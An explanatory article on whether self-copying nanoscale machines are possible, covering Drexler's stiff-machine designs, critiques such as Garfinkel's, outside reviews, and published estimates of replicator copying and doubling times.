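# Air-eating nanotechnology: can self-copying machines be built at the nanoscale, and how fast could they multiply?

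## What nanoscale machines and replicators are

A nanoscale machine is a device with moving parts between about 1 and 1,000 nanometres in size. A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. A replicator is a machine that builds a working copy of itself. Living cells are replicators full of nanoscale machines. Since the 1980s a small number of engineers have argued that people could build artificial replicators, and that some of these could need little more than air and sunlight. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in *Engines Of Creation* (1986). Nobody has yet built such a machine, so the arguments for and against rest on calculations, laboratory work with single atoms and molecules, and what biologists know about cells.

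### Sizes

The landmarks in the table come from the Smithsonian Institution's *Correct Sequence* (2019), a teaching list of small things; the US National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Just How Small Is “Nano”?*; and BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. According to the Initiative, a ball 1 nm wide is to a softball as a softball is to the Earth.

| Object | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
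| Carbon atom, width | 0.1–0.3 nm | Smithsonian Institution |
| Gap between carbon atoms in diamond | 0.15 nm | Smithsonian Institution |
| DNA, width | 2.5 nm | National Nanotechnology Initiative |
| Average protein, width | 3–6 nm | BioNumbers |
| *E. coli*, a common bacterium | 700–1,400 nm wide, 2,000–4,000 nm long | BioNumbers |
| Human hair, width | 80,000–100,000 nm | National Nanotechnology Initiative |

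A micron, or micrometre, is 1,000 nm, about the width of that bacterium. Diamond has roughly 176 carbon atoms per cubic nanometre, so a cubic diamond part 5 nm on a side contains about 22,000 atoms. A solid diamond cube 100 nm on a side, which is too small for an ordinary light microscope to resolve, contains about 176 million.

### What changes as machines shrink

If a machine is made a thousand times smaller in every dimension, its weight falls a billionfold, because weight is proportional to volume, but its surface area falls only a millionfold. Forces that act across surfaces therefore become a thousand times stronger relative to gravity. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) explained that weight and inertia would almost cease to matter at small scales, and that materials would be stronger in proportion to their loads. But parts would stick together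 through van der Waals attraction, the weak pull between molecules that lie close to each other. A tiny nut unscrewed from its bolt would not fall off, and would be hard even to pull away. Feynman also expected oil to act thicker as machines shrank, and he suggested running the bearings dry, since such a small device loses its heat almost at once.

Water also feels thick at this scale, because viscosity affects motion far more than inertia does. The Reynolds number compares the two effects and equals speed times length times density, divided by viscosity. It is around a million for a human swimmer. Judith Armitage (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, gives bacteria an average swimming speed of 25 microns a second, which makes their Reynolds number a few hundred-thousandths. At that value, a bacterium cannot coast when its propeller stops.

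At ordinary temperatures, atoms and molecules are always moving, and their motion constantly shakes small parts at random. This shaking is called thermal noise. Physicists measure it in units of k_BT, which is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, or about 4×10^-21 joules at room temperature. This unit does not depend on the machine's size, while almost every other energy shrinks with the machine. For example, lifting a cube as dense as water by its own height takes more than two trillion k_BT if the cube is 1 millimetre on a side, about 2.4 k_BT if it is 1 micron, and 0.0002 k_BT if it is 100 nm. The energy falls with the fourth power of the side because the weight is proportional to the cube of the side and the height is equal to the side.

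Chemical energies are much larger than k_BT, the scale of thermal energy. ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, releases about 20 k_BT when it reacts, according to BioNumbers, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes roughly 140 k_BT. So room-temperature heat almost never breaks a strongly bonded solid, but it can shake and bend one. How far a part moves depends on its stiffness, the force needed to push it out of place by a given distance, measured in newtons per metre.

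Thermal noise hinders some machinery and helps other machinery. It knocks a swimming bacterium off course, so the cell has to change direction every few seconds to keep heading somewhere useful, as Armitage describes. It also carries an average protein across an *E. coli* cell in about 10 milliseconds, by the BioNumbers estimate, without a motor or conveyor. Much of the disagreement between designers is about whether a machine should resist this motion or use it.

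### The machines inside cells

Every cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins by joining small molecules called amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. A bacterial ribosome is about 20 nm across. It adds 10 to 20 amino acids a second and, according to BioNumbers, gets one wrong in every 1,000 to 10,000. Drexler emphasized the ribosome because it is programmable, meaning that a different strand of RNA produces a different protein. He also pointed out that biologists had separated a ribosome into more than fifty protein and RNA molecules, mixed these in a test tube and got working ribosomes back. The parts had reassembled through thermal motion and selective stickiness alone.

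ATP synthase is a rotary machine about 10 nm in diameter, according to a size chart from NIST, the US standards institute. It consists of two motors on a common shaft and makes most of the ATP in all organisms (Frasch, Bukhari and Yanagisawa, 2022, *F1FO ATP synthase molecular motor mechanisms*). A flow of protons turns one motor, which sits in a membrane. The other has three sites where ATP forms or breaks down, and the shaft turns past them in 120-degree steps.

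The flagellar motor, which drives a bacterium's corkscrew propeller, is about 45 nm across. Armitage gives speeds of about 300 turns a second for motors that run on protons and 1,300 for those that run on sodium ions. *Structure and Dynamics of the Bacterial Flagellar Motor Complex* (Nakamura and Minamino, 2024) describes a drive shaft, a bushing in which the shaft turns, a universal joint and a reversible gear, all built from about 30 kinds of protein. Armitage reports that each of the units that push the rotor round stays in place for only about 30 seconds before it drifts off into the membrane and another takes over.

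With machines like these, *E. coli* copies itself in 20 to 40 minutes when food is plentiful. Drexler argued that life proves self-copying molecular machinery is possible, just as birds prove flight is possible. It is hard to dispute that nanoscale machines can run fast, follow a program and build more of themselves. But the cell's machines are flexible molecules that work in water, and many of them depend on random thermal motion to bring their materials. They are not evidence that a stiff machine would run well in a vacuum, that any machine could set atoms one by one into a diamond, or that an artificial replicator could outgrow a bacterium.

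### Replicators, nanofactories and closure

A free-living replicator finds its own materials and energy in the open environment, as a bacterium in a pond does. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, used the name aerovore for a hypothetical replicator of this kind that feeds on air and sunlight. A nanofactory, by contrast, is a fixed, enclosed system of nanoscale machines whose operators supply power and prepared chemicals. The raw material that either one uses is called its feedstock.

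The free-living kind is much the harder to design. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the whole subject, quote a list of five abilities that it would have to fit into one tiny package:

- mobility, to travel through its surroundings;
- a shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- control, meaning a full set of blueprints and a computer to follow them;
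- metabolism, to break down whatever it meets into simple feedstock;
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into machinery.

The small fabricators in a nanofactory need only the last of these on board, and they go dead when someone unplugs them.

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a replicator can make. Freitas and Merkle add that a fully self-sufficient system must also capture enough energy and carry enough information to run the whole process. Full closure is hard to reach because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may need further machines. Studies of manufacturing in space arrived at 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining parts, most notably microchips, are called "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans have to eat and most other vertebrates make for themselves.

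Drexler saw an advantage here for very small replicators, because their parts are atoms, which come ready-made. This is true, but the difficulty is then getting the right elements. Ordinary air supplies only four in quantity: carbon, hydrogen (in water vapour), oxygen and nitrogen, or CHON. Cells consist mostly of these, and BioNumbers gives the dry matter of *E. coli* the rough formula C4H7O2N, but cells also need phosphorus, sulphur and several metals.

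### Why doubling is fast and why it ends

Doubling time is the time it takes for the number or total mass of replicators to double. A population that starts with mass M₀ and doubles every T seconds has a mass of M₀ × 2^(t/T) after t seconds. Freitas and Merkle reprint the example that made the subject notorious, in which Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also copied itself, the population would double 36 times in ten hours and pass 68 billion. Its mass would reach a tonne in less than a day and exceed the mass of the Earth in less than two, although Drexler said the chemicals would run out long before then.

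The same calculation applies to bacteria. If a cell of 10^-15 kilograms kept doubling every 20 minutes, its descendants would be as heavy as the Earth after about 44 hours. This hasn't happened in more than three billion years because bacteria run out of food, space or warmth, or other organisms eat them.

Freitas put the carbon in all living things at about 1.1×10^15 kilograms. A replicator of 1.7×10^-18 kilograms, assumed for simplicity to be all carbon, would need about 109 doublings to use it all, and the last doubling would use as much carbon as all the earlier ones combined. Starting with more replicators would change little, since twenty doublings amount to a millionfold increase, as Freitas and Merkle note.

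Distance also slows growth. Replicators in the middle of a crowd run out of raw material, so only those at the edge can multiply, and the population no longer doubles at a steady rate. Freitas calculated that machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the planet from a single point, however fast they copy themselves. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut that to six hours. Energy and scarce elements may limit growth sooner than either carbon or distance.

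### Where the idea came from

In a talk at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959, Feynman said he saw nothing in the laws of physics against arranging atoms one by one. Many people date the field from that talk, though Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks how influential it was. In 1986 Drexler described "assemblers", programmable devices that would build things by bonding molecules at chosen places, and he warned about free-living ones. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough "bacteria" that ate anything could turn the living world to dust within days. Insiders already called this the "gray goo problem", and the name stuck, although he remarked that the machines need be neither grey nor gooey. His 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* presented designs for stiff machinery.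 By 2004, in a paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, he considered free-living replicators unnecessary because nanofactories could do the useful work, and he thought weapons were the greater worry.

Physicists have learned to move single atoms with the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), an instrument that images and shifts atoms with a fine probe held just above a surface. The NIST chart shows a ring of 48 iron atoms, 14 nm across, built one atom at a time with an STM. Moving single atoms is still a long way from running a factory. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, reviewed the prospects for building large objects with atomic precision and found no scientific consensus that it is feasible even in principle.

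Researchers hold three views on how nanoscale machines could be built. Drexler and his allies think they could be made of diamondoid, which in this literature means any stiff, strongly bonded solid like diamond. These machines would build by mechanosynthesis, pressing or pulling molecules together mechanically to form chemical bonds at chosen places. The physicist Richard Jones and others favour soft machinery like that of cells, made of flexible molecules that work in water and use thermal noise. Others think that cruder designs, or mixtures of living and artificial parts, would be enough to make a working replicator.

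## The case for stiff molecular machinery

Drexler's case for diamondoid machines consists almost entirely of calculations. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), put together the mathematics for modelling nanometre-sized moving parts and applied it to the design of computers and factories. A year later, his book *Nanosystems* extended this work to sixteen chapters, on subjects ranging from the thermal bending of rods to the plumbing of a cooling system.

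### Exploratory engineering

Drexler designed machines that no existing workshop could build, to find out what the laws of physics would allow a future workshop to make. He calls this exploratory engineering, and describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*.

Drexler's usual example is the rocket. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he explains that physicists in the early twentieth century understood rocket propulsion, but nobody had the engineering experience or metalworking techniques to build a large spacecraft. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky still worked out that rockets could leave the Earth, and in the 1930s members of the British Interplanetary Society argued on paper that a flight to the Moon was possible.

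To keep such work from turning into speculation, Drexler avoids physical effects that scientists understand poorly, or picks a design that would work however the uncertainty is resolved. He also prefers parts that are easy to analyse to parts that would perform best or be easiest to make. If the analysis is right, the design sets a lower bound on how good future machines could be, and they might be much better. Drexler needs only one design to work. In a passage that the website Farnam Street reprints, he contrasts this with science, saying that engineers with several workable designs are sure to succeed, whereas all but one of several plausible scientific theories must be wrong.

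A lower bound of this kind does not give a date, a cost or a route from present tools to the finished machine. It also fails if the designer has overlooked a way the machine could break down. The comparison with rockets understates this risk, because a rocket's top speed follows from one short equation, while a nanofactory would need a great many chemical reactions and moving parts to work together. Tsiolkovsky is also a selective example, since he is famous because he turned out to be right.

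### From stiff solids to a production line

Diamond is stiff because each of its carbon atoms has four covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Together these bonds form a rigid three-dimensional net, so a diamond part cannot bend without straining many strong bonds at once. A protein, by contrast, is a chain held in its folded shape mostly by much weaker attractions.

Drexler points out in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that stiff solids are also easier to model. Small errors in the calculated forces hardly change the shape of a stiff part. Its atoms form interlocking rings that allow only one shape, so the designer does not have to predict how it will fold. But these solids are among the hardest things to make to an exact pattern. Drexler accepts that present technology forces a choice between devices that a laboratory could aim to build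 and devices that a computer can model reliably, and he chose to study the second kind.

The next step is to show that a stiff part stays in place despite thermal noise. Suppose that a part behaves like a weight on a spring of stiffness k. Pushing it a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of ½kx². Heat gives the spring an average energy of ½k_BT for each direction in which the part can move. If σ is the typical (root-mean-square) displacement, then ½kσ² = ½k_BT, and so

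σ = √(k_BT/k)

The part's mass does not appear in the formula, so a heavier part shakes more slowly but just as far. At 300 K, k_BT is 4.14×10^-21 joules. For a stiffness of 10 N/m, σ² is 4.14×10^-22 square metres and σ is about 0.02 nm. A protein-like part with a stiffness near 0.1 N/m moves ten times as far, about 0.2 nm. The table compares these distances with a typical bond length of 0.15 nm.

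| Stiffness | Typical displacement at 300 K | Displacement ÷ bond length | Energy to push the part 0.15 nm off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.20 nm | 1.4 | 0.27 k_BT |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 0.14 | 27 k_BT |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 0.10 | 54 k_BT |

At any moment, the protein-like part has a nearly even chance of being more than a bond length off target along a given direction. For the 10 N/m part, the chance is about 2 in 10 trillion. Drexler aims for a stiffness above 20 N/m to get an energy barrier of more than 50 k_BT between the right position and a wrong one.

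The stiffness in the formula is that of everything between the tool tip and the workpiece, including the arm, its joints and its base. Freitas and Merkle stress this in discussing their own design. Parts in a chain behave like springs joined end to end, so two parts of 20 N/m make a chain of 10 N/m, and one floppy joint is enough to make the whole machine too floppy.

An arm's stiffness also depends on its shape. The stiffness of a round rod at its free end is 3πEd⁴/(64L³), where d is its width, L is its length and E is the stiffness of the material. For a solid diamond rod 100 nm long and 30 nm wide, this gives about 120 N/m. A rod half as wide would have only about 7 N/m, which is why Drexler made his assembler arms "thick and stubby", a phrase Freitas and Merkle quote. Proteins are roughly a thousand times less stiff than diamond, so a protein rod the size of the first one would have about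 0.1 N/m. Shrinking a rod tenfold in every dimension also makes it ten times less stiff, so even a diamond arm cannot hold its tip steady if it is too small.

The third step is to use this steadiness to control chemistry. In a flask, molecules collide in every position and orientation, so chemists must choose molecules that react only at the right place. A machine that holds a molecule can bring it to one site and keep it away from others. It can therefore use very reactive molecules, such as radicals, which have an unpaired electron and would attack almost anything in a flask. It can also push molecules together, which adds energy to a reaction that would otherwise be too slow.

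Small errors of position do not add up. If a molecule arrives 0.02 nm off target but bonds to the right atom, the bond pulls it to the proper distance, and the next molecule meets a surface with no trace of the error. Each step in Drexler's scheme either succeeds completely or fails completely. He contrasts this with ordinary factories, where small inaccuracies build up and can ruin the product.

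But stiffness alone doesn't guarantee the right reaction. A well-aimed molecule might stay attached to its tool, or the surface atoms might rearrange. Only quantum-mechanical calculations or experiments on particular reactions can show whether they work as intended. *Nanosystems* considers several ways of building diamond, including adding small groups of atoms step by step, laying down strands and attaching larger clusters. Under Drexler's method, only one of them has to work.

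Finally, many stations in series would make a production line. Drexler notes that ribosomes already bind reactive molecules, position them and join them in a programmed order. A nanofactory would do this with other materials and pass the workpiece from one station to the next. The error rate limits how large a flawless part can be. Freitas and Merkle describe a minimal assembler of about 20 million atoms. Drexler thought one error in 100 million operations would be acceptable for it. At one operation per atom, each copy would have about 0.2 errors on average, so roughly four copies in five would have none. For mature systems, Drexler expected about one error in 10^15 operations.

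### The components of *Nanosystems*

Drexler modelled his components at two levels of detail. Molecular mechanics treats atoms as balls and bonds as springs, and calculates the position of every atom. A "bounded continuum" model treats a part as a block of uniform solid with corrections for its surface. It gives the part's size, stiffness and energy loss, but not the positions of its atoms.

The bearings have the most complete designs. Freitas's book *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes one with 206 atoms, in which a small shaft turns inside a ring 2.2 nm across. The pattern of atoms repeats six times around the shaft and fourteen times around the ring. If the numbers matched, all the bumps on the shaft would drop into hollows in the ring together, and the shaft would stick. With six and fourteen, the bumps reach the hollows at different times and their effects mostly cancel, so the shaft meets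 42 very low barriers per turn instead of a few high ones. Drexler and Merkle also designed a bearing of 2,808 atoms, 4.8 nm across, with ridges that stop the shaft from sliding out. They used molecular mechanics to check that its bond lengths, angles and strains were reasonable. Those checks suggest that the finished bearing would hold together, but they do not show how to make it.

*Nanosystems* covers most of the gears in an engineering handbook, from spur and worm gears to planetary ones. Research groups at NASA and the California Institute of Technology later simulated gears and a pump using molecular dynamics, which calculates the motion of every atom in very short time steps. Freitas and Merkle infer from the results that the devices should work well even far above their design speeds. Such simulations usually cover a few billionths of a second or less, too short to reveal slow wear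 or rare chemical damage, so measurements of friction are a better test.

A sorting rotor is a wheel in the factory wall that selects molecules from a liquid, using pockets around its rim that fit one kind of molecule. A pocket facing the liquid fills up, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule out on the inner side. Some pockets will pick up the wrong molecule, so Drexler's design puts several wheels in a row, each purifying what the last one delivered. Drexler described the principle and made estimates, but somebody would still have to design a pocket for each molecule. The minimal assembler makes this easier by using feedstock molecules that chemists prepare in advance, each with a distinctive "handle" of several dozen atoms that fits the pocket.

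The molecules go from the rotors to conveyor mills. Belts and rollers carry reactive molecules on one side and unfinished parts on the other, and press them together where the belts meet. Each mill repeats one operation, up to about 100 million times a second by Drexler's estimate. *Nanosystems* estimates the mills' size, mass, error rate and energy loss, and describes a design in which faulty mills shut down instead of passing on bad parts. It does not give a complete atomic layout for a mill.

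The manipulator arm handles work that needs more flexibility. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, it would contain about 4 million atoms, not counting its base and its external power and controls. Its stiffness would be about 25 N/m, so a force of a billionth of a newton would bend it by 0.04 nm. At body temperature, thermal motion would move its tip by about 0.01 nm. Drive shafts inside the arm would turn about 700 times for each turn of a tube segment, which would let the arm extend in steps of about 0.001 nm. The number of atoms is an estimate because these figures come from a bounded-continuum design. Merkle's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, in MIT Technology Review, describes a similar arm with roughly 100 moving parts and no lubricant, since a molecule of oil would act like grit.

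Critics have asked why such an arm should look like an industrial robot. A jointed arm 200 or 300 nm long could move a tool 100 nm. The obvious alternative is the kind of crystal that moves the probe in an STM by changing length under a voltage. Freitas and Merkle point out that if the crystal stretches by 1 per cent, it has to be 10,000 nm long to move the tool the same distance.

Drexler's computer works by sliding rods. Each rod moves lengthwise in a channel and has knobs on its side. Where two rods cross, a knob on one can block the other, depending on how far the first rod has slid. One position of a rod stands for 0 and another for 1, so the inputs determine whether a rod can move, as in an electronic logic gate. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists claims that a gate would take up about 10 cubic nanometres and switch in 0.1 nanoseconds. Drexler calculated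 the rods' motion, energy loss and thermal errors with a bounded-continuum model, though it is not clear that noise leaves enough margin for the rods to work reliably at that speed. He drew only some of the knobs in atomic detail.

The complete factory is the least detailed design. Its ten stages use larger and larger machines to join larger and larger blocks. Mills make blocks up to about a micron across, and arms then assemble these into products weighing about a kilogram. *Nanosystems* works out the factory's mass, energy use, delays and spare capacity, much as an engineer would in a first study of a chemical plant. If the factory could make all its own components, it could make another factory.

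### Garfinkel's critique and Drexler's reply

Chemists were raising objections before *Nanosystems* came out. In the summer of 1990, the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a four-part debate between Drexler and Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist with a degree in chemistry. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) reported what chemists at MIT had told him about Drexler's ideas.

One of them, Robert Silbey, objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Drexler answered that everything vibrates and bends, and machines work anyway. The amount of movement is what matters, he said, and he had calculated it for both his logic rods and his assembler arms. This answers the general objection well, but it also commits him to stiffnesses of 10 N/m or more, which the protein machines of cells do not seem to need.

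Garfinkel also doubted that a robot arm could handle atoms, because a lone atom would stick to the arm and removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Larger fragments are easier to release, but in living things nearly every fragment needs its own specially shaped protein. Drexler replied that the arm would hold ready-made tools with a standard handle, not lone atoms, and that a typical operation might add three atoms to the workpiece and remove one. A limited set of tools could make many products, just as a limited set of reactions does in organic chemistry. Garfinkel thought this only restated the question, and he had a point, because Drexler did not say in the debate what the tools were.

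Garfinkel and Drexler also argued about how the machine would find its materials. Garfinkel reasoned that it could not look for molecules with X-rays, because producing them would break it apart, and that nature relies on diffusion instead. Drexler agreed about the X-rays and said that the parts would come on a conveyor. Garfinkel asked how they would get onto it. Drexler had already explained that molecules would drift through the surrounding liquid until they stuck to selective binding sites. So even the stiff design depends on thermal motion to collect molecules, and excludes it only from the later steps.

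The most technical dispute was over a ring of four carbon atoms in one of the knobs of the rod computer. The MIT chemist Rick Danheiser had told Garfinkel that some of Drexler's structures could not possibly exist. The ring resembles cyclobutadiene, which starts to react at only 25 degrees above absolute zero, and Garfinkel asked how a computer made with such rings could last. Drexler explained that cyclobutadiene molecules react with each other at that temperature rather than falling apart, so a machine could prevent the reaction by holding the rings apart. He telephoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed. Garfinkel also objected that four-membered rings force carbon bonds into unnatural right angles. This strains the bonds, but cyclobutane, a simple ring of four carbon atoms, is stable at room temperature. Drexler had the stronger argument, though it concerned only one small part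 of the computer.

Garfinkel's remaining complaint was about Drexler's method. If he proved that one arrangement of atoms was unstable, he wrote, Drexler would only have to propose another. That is true, and Drexler could fairly do so, because one bad design does not refute the claim that some design will work. But his claim also requires a complete set of parts that work together, and each replacement must pass the same tests as the original.

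Garfinkel ended by predicting that future manufacturing would look much more like chemistry and biology than like Drexler's machines. Drexler replied, "amen!" He said he had never meant his designs as predictions, only as evidence that machines with certain abilities are physically possible. He doubted that anyone would ever build them, because by the time engineers had the tools, they would also have better designs.

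### Later clarifications and outside reviews

Drexler has spent much of the time since then explaining what he did not claim. Many critics attacked the idea of a "universal assembler" that could make anything. Freitas and Merkle found this term only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation* and nowhere in *Nanosystems*. *Engines of Creation* says that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". But the critics had some reason for their reading, because the same book, as quoted by GiveWell, also says that assemblers could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

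In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler asked readers to judge the two books separately. *Engines* covered a wider range of possibilities to a looser standard of proof, while *Nanosystems* made a narrower case for factories that use a limited range of materials. He also expected the first machines to be soft devices that would assemble themselves from biological molecules, work in water and position their tools to within about a nanometre. Thermal noise would keep them from placing small molecules accurately, as the formula for σ implies. They would instead uncover chosen sites on a surface and let molecules from the liquid attach themselves there. Engineers could then use soft machines to build stiffer ones, and gradually stop using water. The case for stiffness therefore applies to the mature nanofactory, which would still guide reactive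 molecules mechanically, rather than to the first machines.

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations at the request of Congress. According to GiveWell, the committee did not identify any specific technical flaw, but concluded that the reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such factories could attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It found the work hard to evaluate because it fits neither ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build soon. The committee recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though GiveWell notes that the society mostly discussed the ideas in *Engines*.

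Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, found that the mathematics in Drexler's *Nanosystems* "seems to work enough to be interesting", even if the machines turned out slower or weaker than Drexler calculated. The review had reached only the fifth chapter, on positional uncertainty, so it had not yet covered friction, mechanosynthesis or the components. Rintamaki also counted only a handful of relevant experiments. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), including Freitas and Merkle, have since reported work in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* on mechanosynthetic donation and abstraction, the adding and removing of atoms that the scheme depends on.

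## Self-copying designs and the doubling times claimed for them

If stiff machines worked as Drexler calculated, they could probably copy themselves quickly. Designers have published copying times ranging from about 100 seconds to more than a day. Depending on the design, the speed of the arms, the flow of instructions or the supply of energy sets the copying time.

### Why small machines should copy quickly

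The stress in a swinging arm depends on its density and the square of its tip speed, but not on its length. A small arm can therefore move its tip about as fast as a large one, over a shorter distance. A factory robot with a 1 metre arm takes about a second to move its tip 1 metre at 1 metre a second. At the same speed, a 100 nm arm would take a ten-millionth of a second to move its tip 100 nm. Drexler assumed a slower tip speed of 1 centimetre a second and arcs of 10 nm, which allows a million movements a second.

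If assembly is the slowest step, then

copying time = N ÷ (n × r)

where N is the number of atoms in the machine, n is the number of arms working at once, and r is the number of atoms each arm places per second. Drexler's original replicator, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, had about 100 million atoms in its computer and fewer than 150 million altogether. He raised the total to a billion to leave a margin for error. One arm placing a million atoms a second would then need 1,000 seconds, which is where his well-known figure comes from.

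In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas assumed a machine of 100 million atoms and calculated that it could copy itself in 100 seconds. He estimated that a hundred laboratory probe microscopes, each placing one atom a second, would need about 12 days to build the first machine. After that, 48 generations of copying would take 80 minutes and produce almost 300 trillion machines. Copying is essential to such plans because a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram of product.

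The formula gives only a minimum time, because it assumes the next molecule and the next instruction are always ready. At a million placements a second, each placement can take only a microsecond. Freitas noted that a part 2 nm wide drifts only about 26 nm through warm water in that time. Faster arms would make it harder to supply parts in time and would also give off more heat. In his 2000 paper, Freitas considered tips moving at 1 metre a second, which might cut the copying time of a 70-million-atom replicator from 100 seconds to about one. He thought this was probably unachievable, because hotter parts shake more, make more mistakes and wear out sooner.

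### Copying time and mass

Living things also reproduce faster when they are small. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of them real and some only proposed. The line through their data is

t = 1.78×10^7 × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M is in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times heavier therefore takes ten times as long. The formula gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10^-15 kilograms and almost seven months for a replicator of 1 kilogram.

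Three of the artificial replicators are designs for large machines that use no nanotechnology. They are a space probe that Freitas proposed, a factory on the Moon that NASA studied in the early 1980s, and a colony of desert robots called auxons that Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt described in 1995.

| Replicator | Mass | Copying time in the design | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |
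| Lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Auxons | 20 kg each | 4.6 months | 14 months |

Lackner and Wendt's proposed self-copying machines, called auxons, would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and would use soil, air and sunlight. According to Freitas and Merkle, some would scrape up the top inch of desert and carry it to electric ovens, which would extract iron, aluminium and silicon at up to 2,300 °C. Others would turn these into machine parts and solar panels. The colony would double every three to six months, but Lackner and Wendt did not show that it could make all its own parts and materials.

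All three designs are within a factor of ten of the line, on a chart that covers nearly 20 powers of ten in mass. This is weak evidence, because nobody has built any of the designs and the copying times are their designers' estimates. The mass given for the auxons is also for a single robot, but only the whole colony can copy itself.

How fast a replicator copies itself depends on how much work the copying takes, as well as on its mass. One replicator made of LEGO copies itself far faster than its mass would suggest, because it only has to join a few ready-made parts. A machine that starts from raw chemicals has much more to do. Freitas and Merkle thought that nanoscale replicators would probably end up 10 to 100 times faster than living things of the same size, but an assembler they designed would be at least 1,000 times slower than its mass would suggest.

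They also expected machines to follow a slightly different rule, with copying time proportional to the cube root of mass. If a factory doubles in every dimension, a copy of it needs eight times as much material, but the factory's output opening has only four times the area. If material moves through the opening at the same speed, copying takes twice as long.

Freitas and Merkle used these trends to explain why nobody sells self-copying factories. Increasing capacity a millionfold takes 20 doublings. If each one takes between a month and a year, the owner waits 2 to 20 years and ends up with an obsolete factory. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, the same growth would take about five and a half hours. (Freitas and Merkle give two and a half days, but this does not match their own figures.)

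### From one assembler to a factory

Merkle worked on his hydrocarbon assembler from 1998 to 2000. He tried to keep it simple, but it had to build stiff hydrocarbons such as diamond, which ruled out the simplest designs. Freitas and Merkle describe a graphite tube 200 nm wide and 1,000 nm long, filled with pressurized neon and floating in a liquid that contains its feedstock. It would have no computer. An operator would power and steer its machinery by sending 10 million pressure pulses a second through the liquid to push two pistons. The assembler would build two copies of itself, with their casings rolled up like sleeping bags, and then burst to release them.

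Merkle allowed for a billion atoms per cycle and 1,000 pulses per atom, or a trillion pulses, which take about 28 hours. The assembler would therefore place only 10,000 atoms a second, a hundredth of Drexler's rate, because its instructions arrive so slowly. If the time per cycle is proportional to the number of copies k, the growth rate is proportional to ln(k)/k. Among whole numbers this is highest at three, so making three copies before bursting would give a growth rate about 6 per cent higher than making two.

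The desktop factory Drexler described in 1992 would weigh about 1 kilogram and make about 1 kilogram of product an hour. Its larger machines work more slowly than its smaller ones, but they handle larger blocks, so they can keep up. Drexler pointed out that if every machine joined a thousand pieces into one, ten levels of assembly would be enough to get from molecules to a car. The factory could copy itself in about an hour, but only if it could make all its own parts, as Freitas and Merkle note.

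*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) gives the most detailed account of how to get from an assembler to a factory. Chris Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American advocacy group. He assumed a working fabricator, roughly like Merkle's, and designed the rest of the factory around it. Each fabricator makes a block about its own size, 200 nm on a side. Simple cranes join eight blocks into a larger one, then eight of those into a still larger one, and so on until the factory produces eight cubes about 5 centimetres on a side. The factory contains about 2×10^17 fabricators. More than a third of these are spares, because background radiation would destroy some 10 billion in every production cycle.

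Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagined a similar appliance in almost every home, using piped gas and selling for about $4,400. He assumed it would have the same output as Drexler's factory but weigh ten times as much. He gave no copying time, but the appliance would need at least 10 hours to produce its own mass. He expected manufacturers to stop owners from copying it, since copying would destroy the manufacturers' business.

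| Design | Size | Feedstock | Power | Claimed copying time | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's desktop system | about 1 kg | small organic molecules in solution | outside supply | about 1 hour | The system can make all its own parts |
| Merkle's hydrocarbon assembler | 200 × 1,000 nm | molecules dissolved in the surrounding liquid | pressure pulses | about 28 hours | 1,000 pulses are enough to place each atom |
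| Phoenix's primitive nanofactory | 9.4 kg, about 1 metre wide | prepared chemicals in the cooling fluid | about 200 kW | 9 to 12 hours | Each fabricator can build a block its own size in 3 hours |
| Freitas's personal nanofactory | 10 kg | acetylene or propane | outside supply | at least 10 hours, from its output | It can make 1 kg an hour, including all its own parts |

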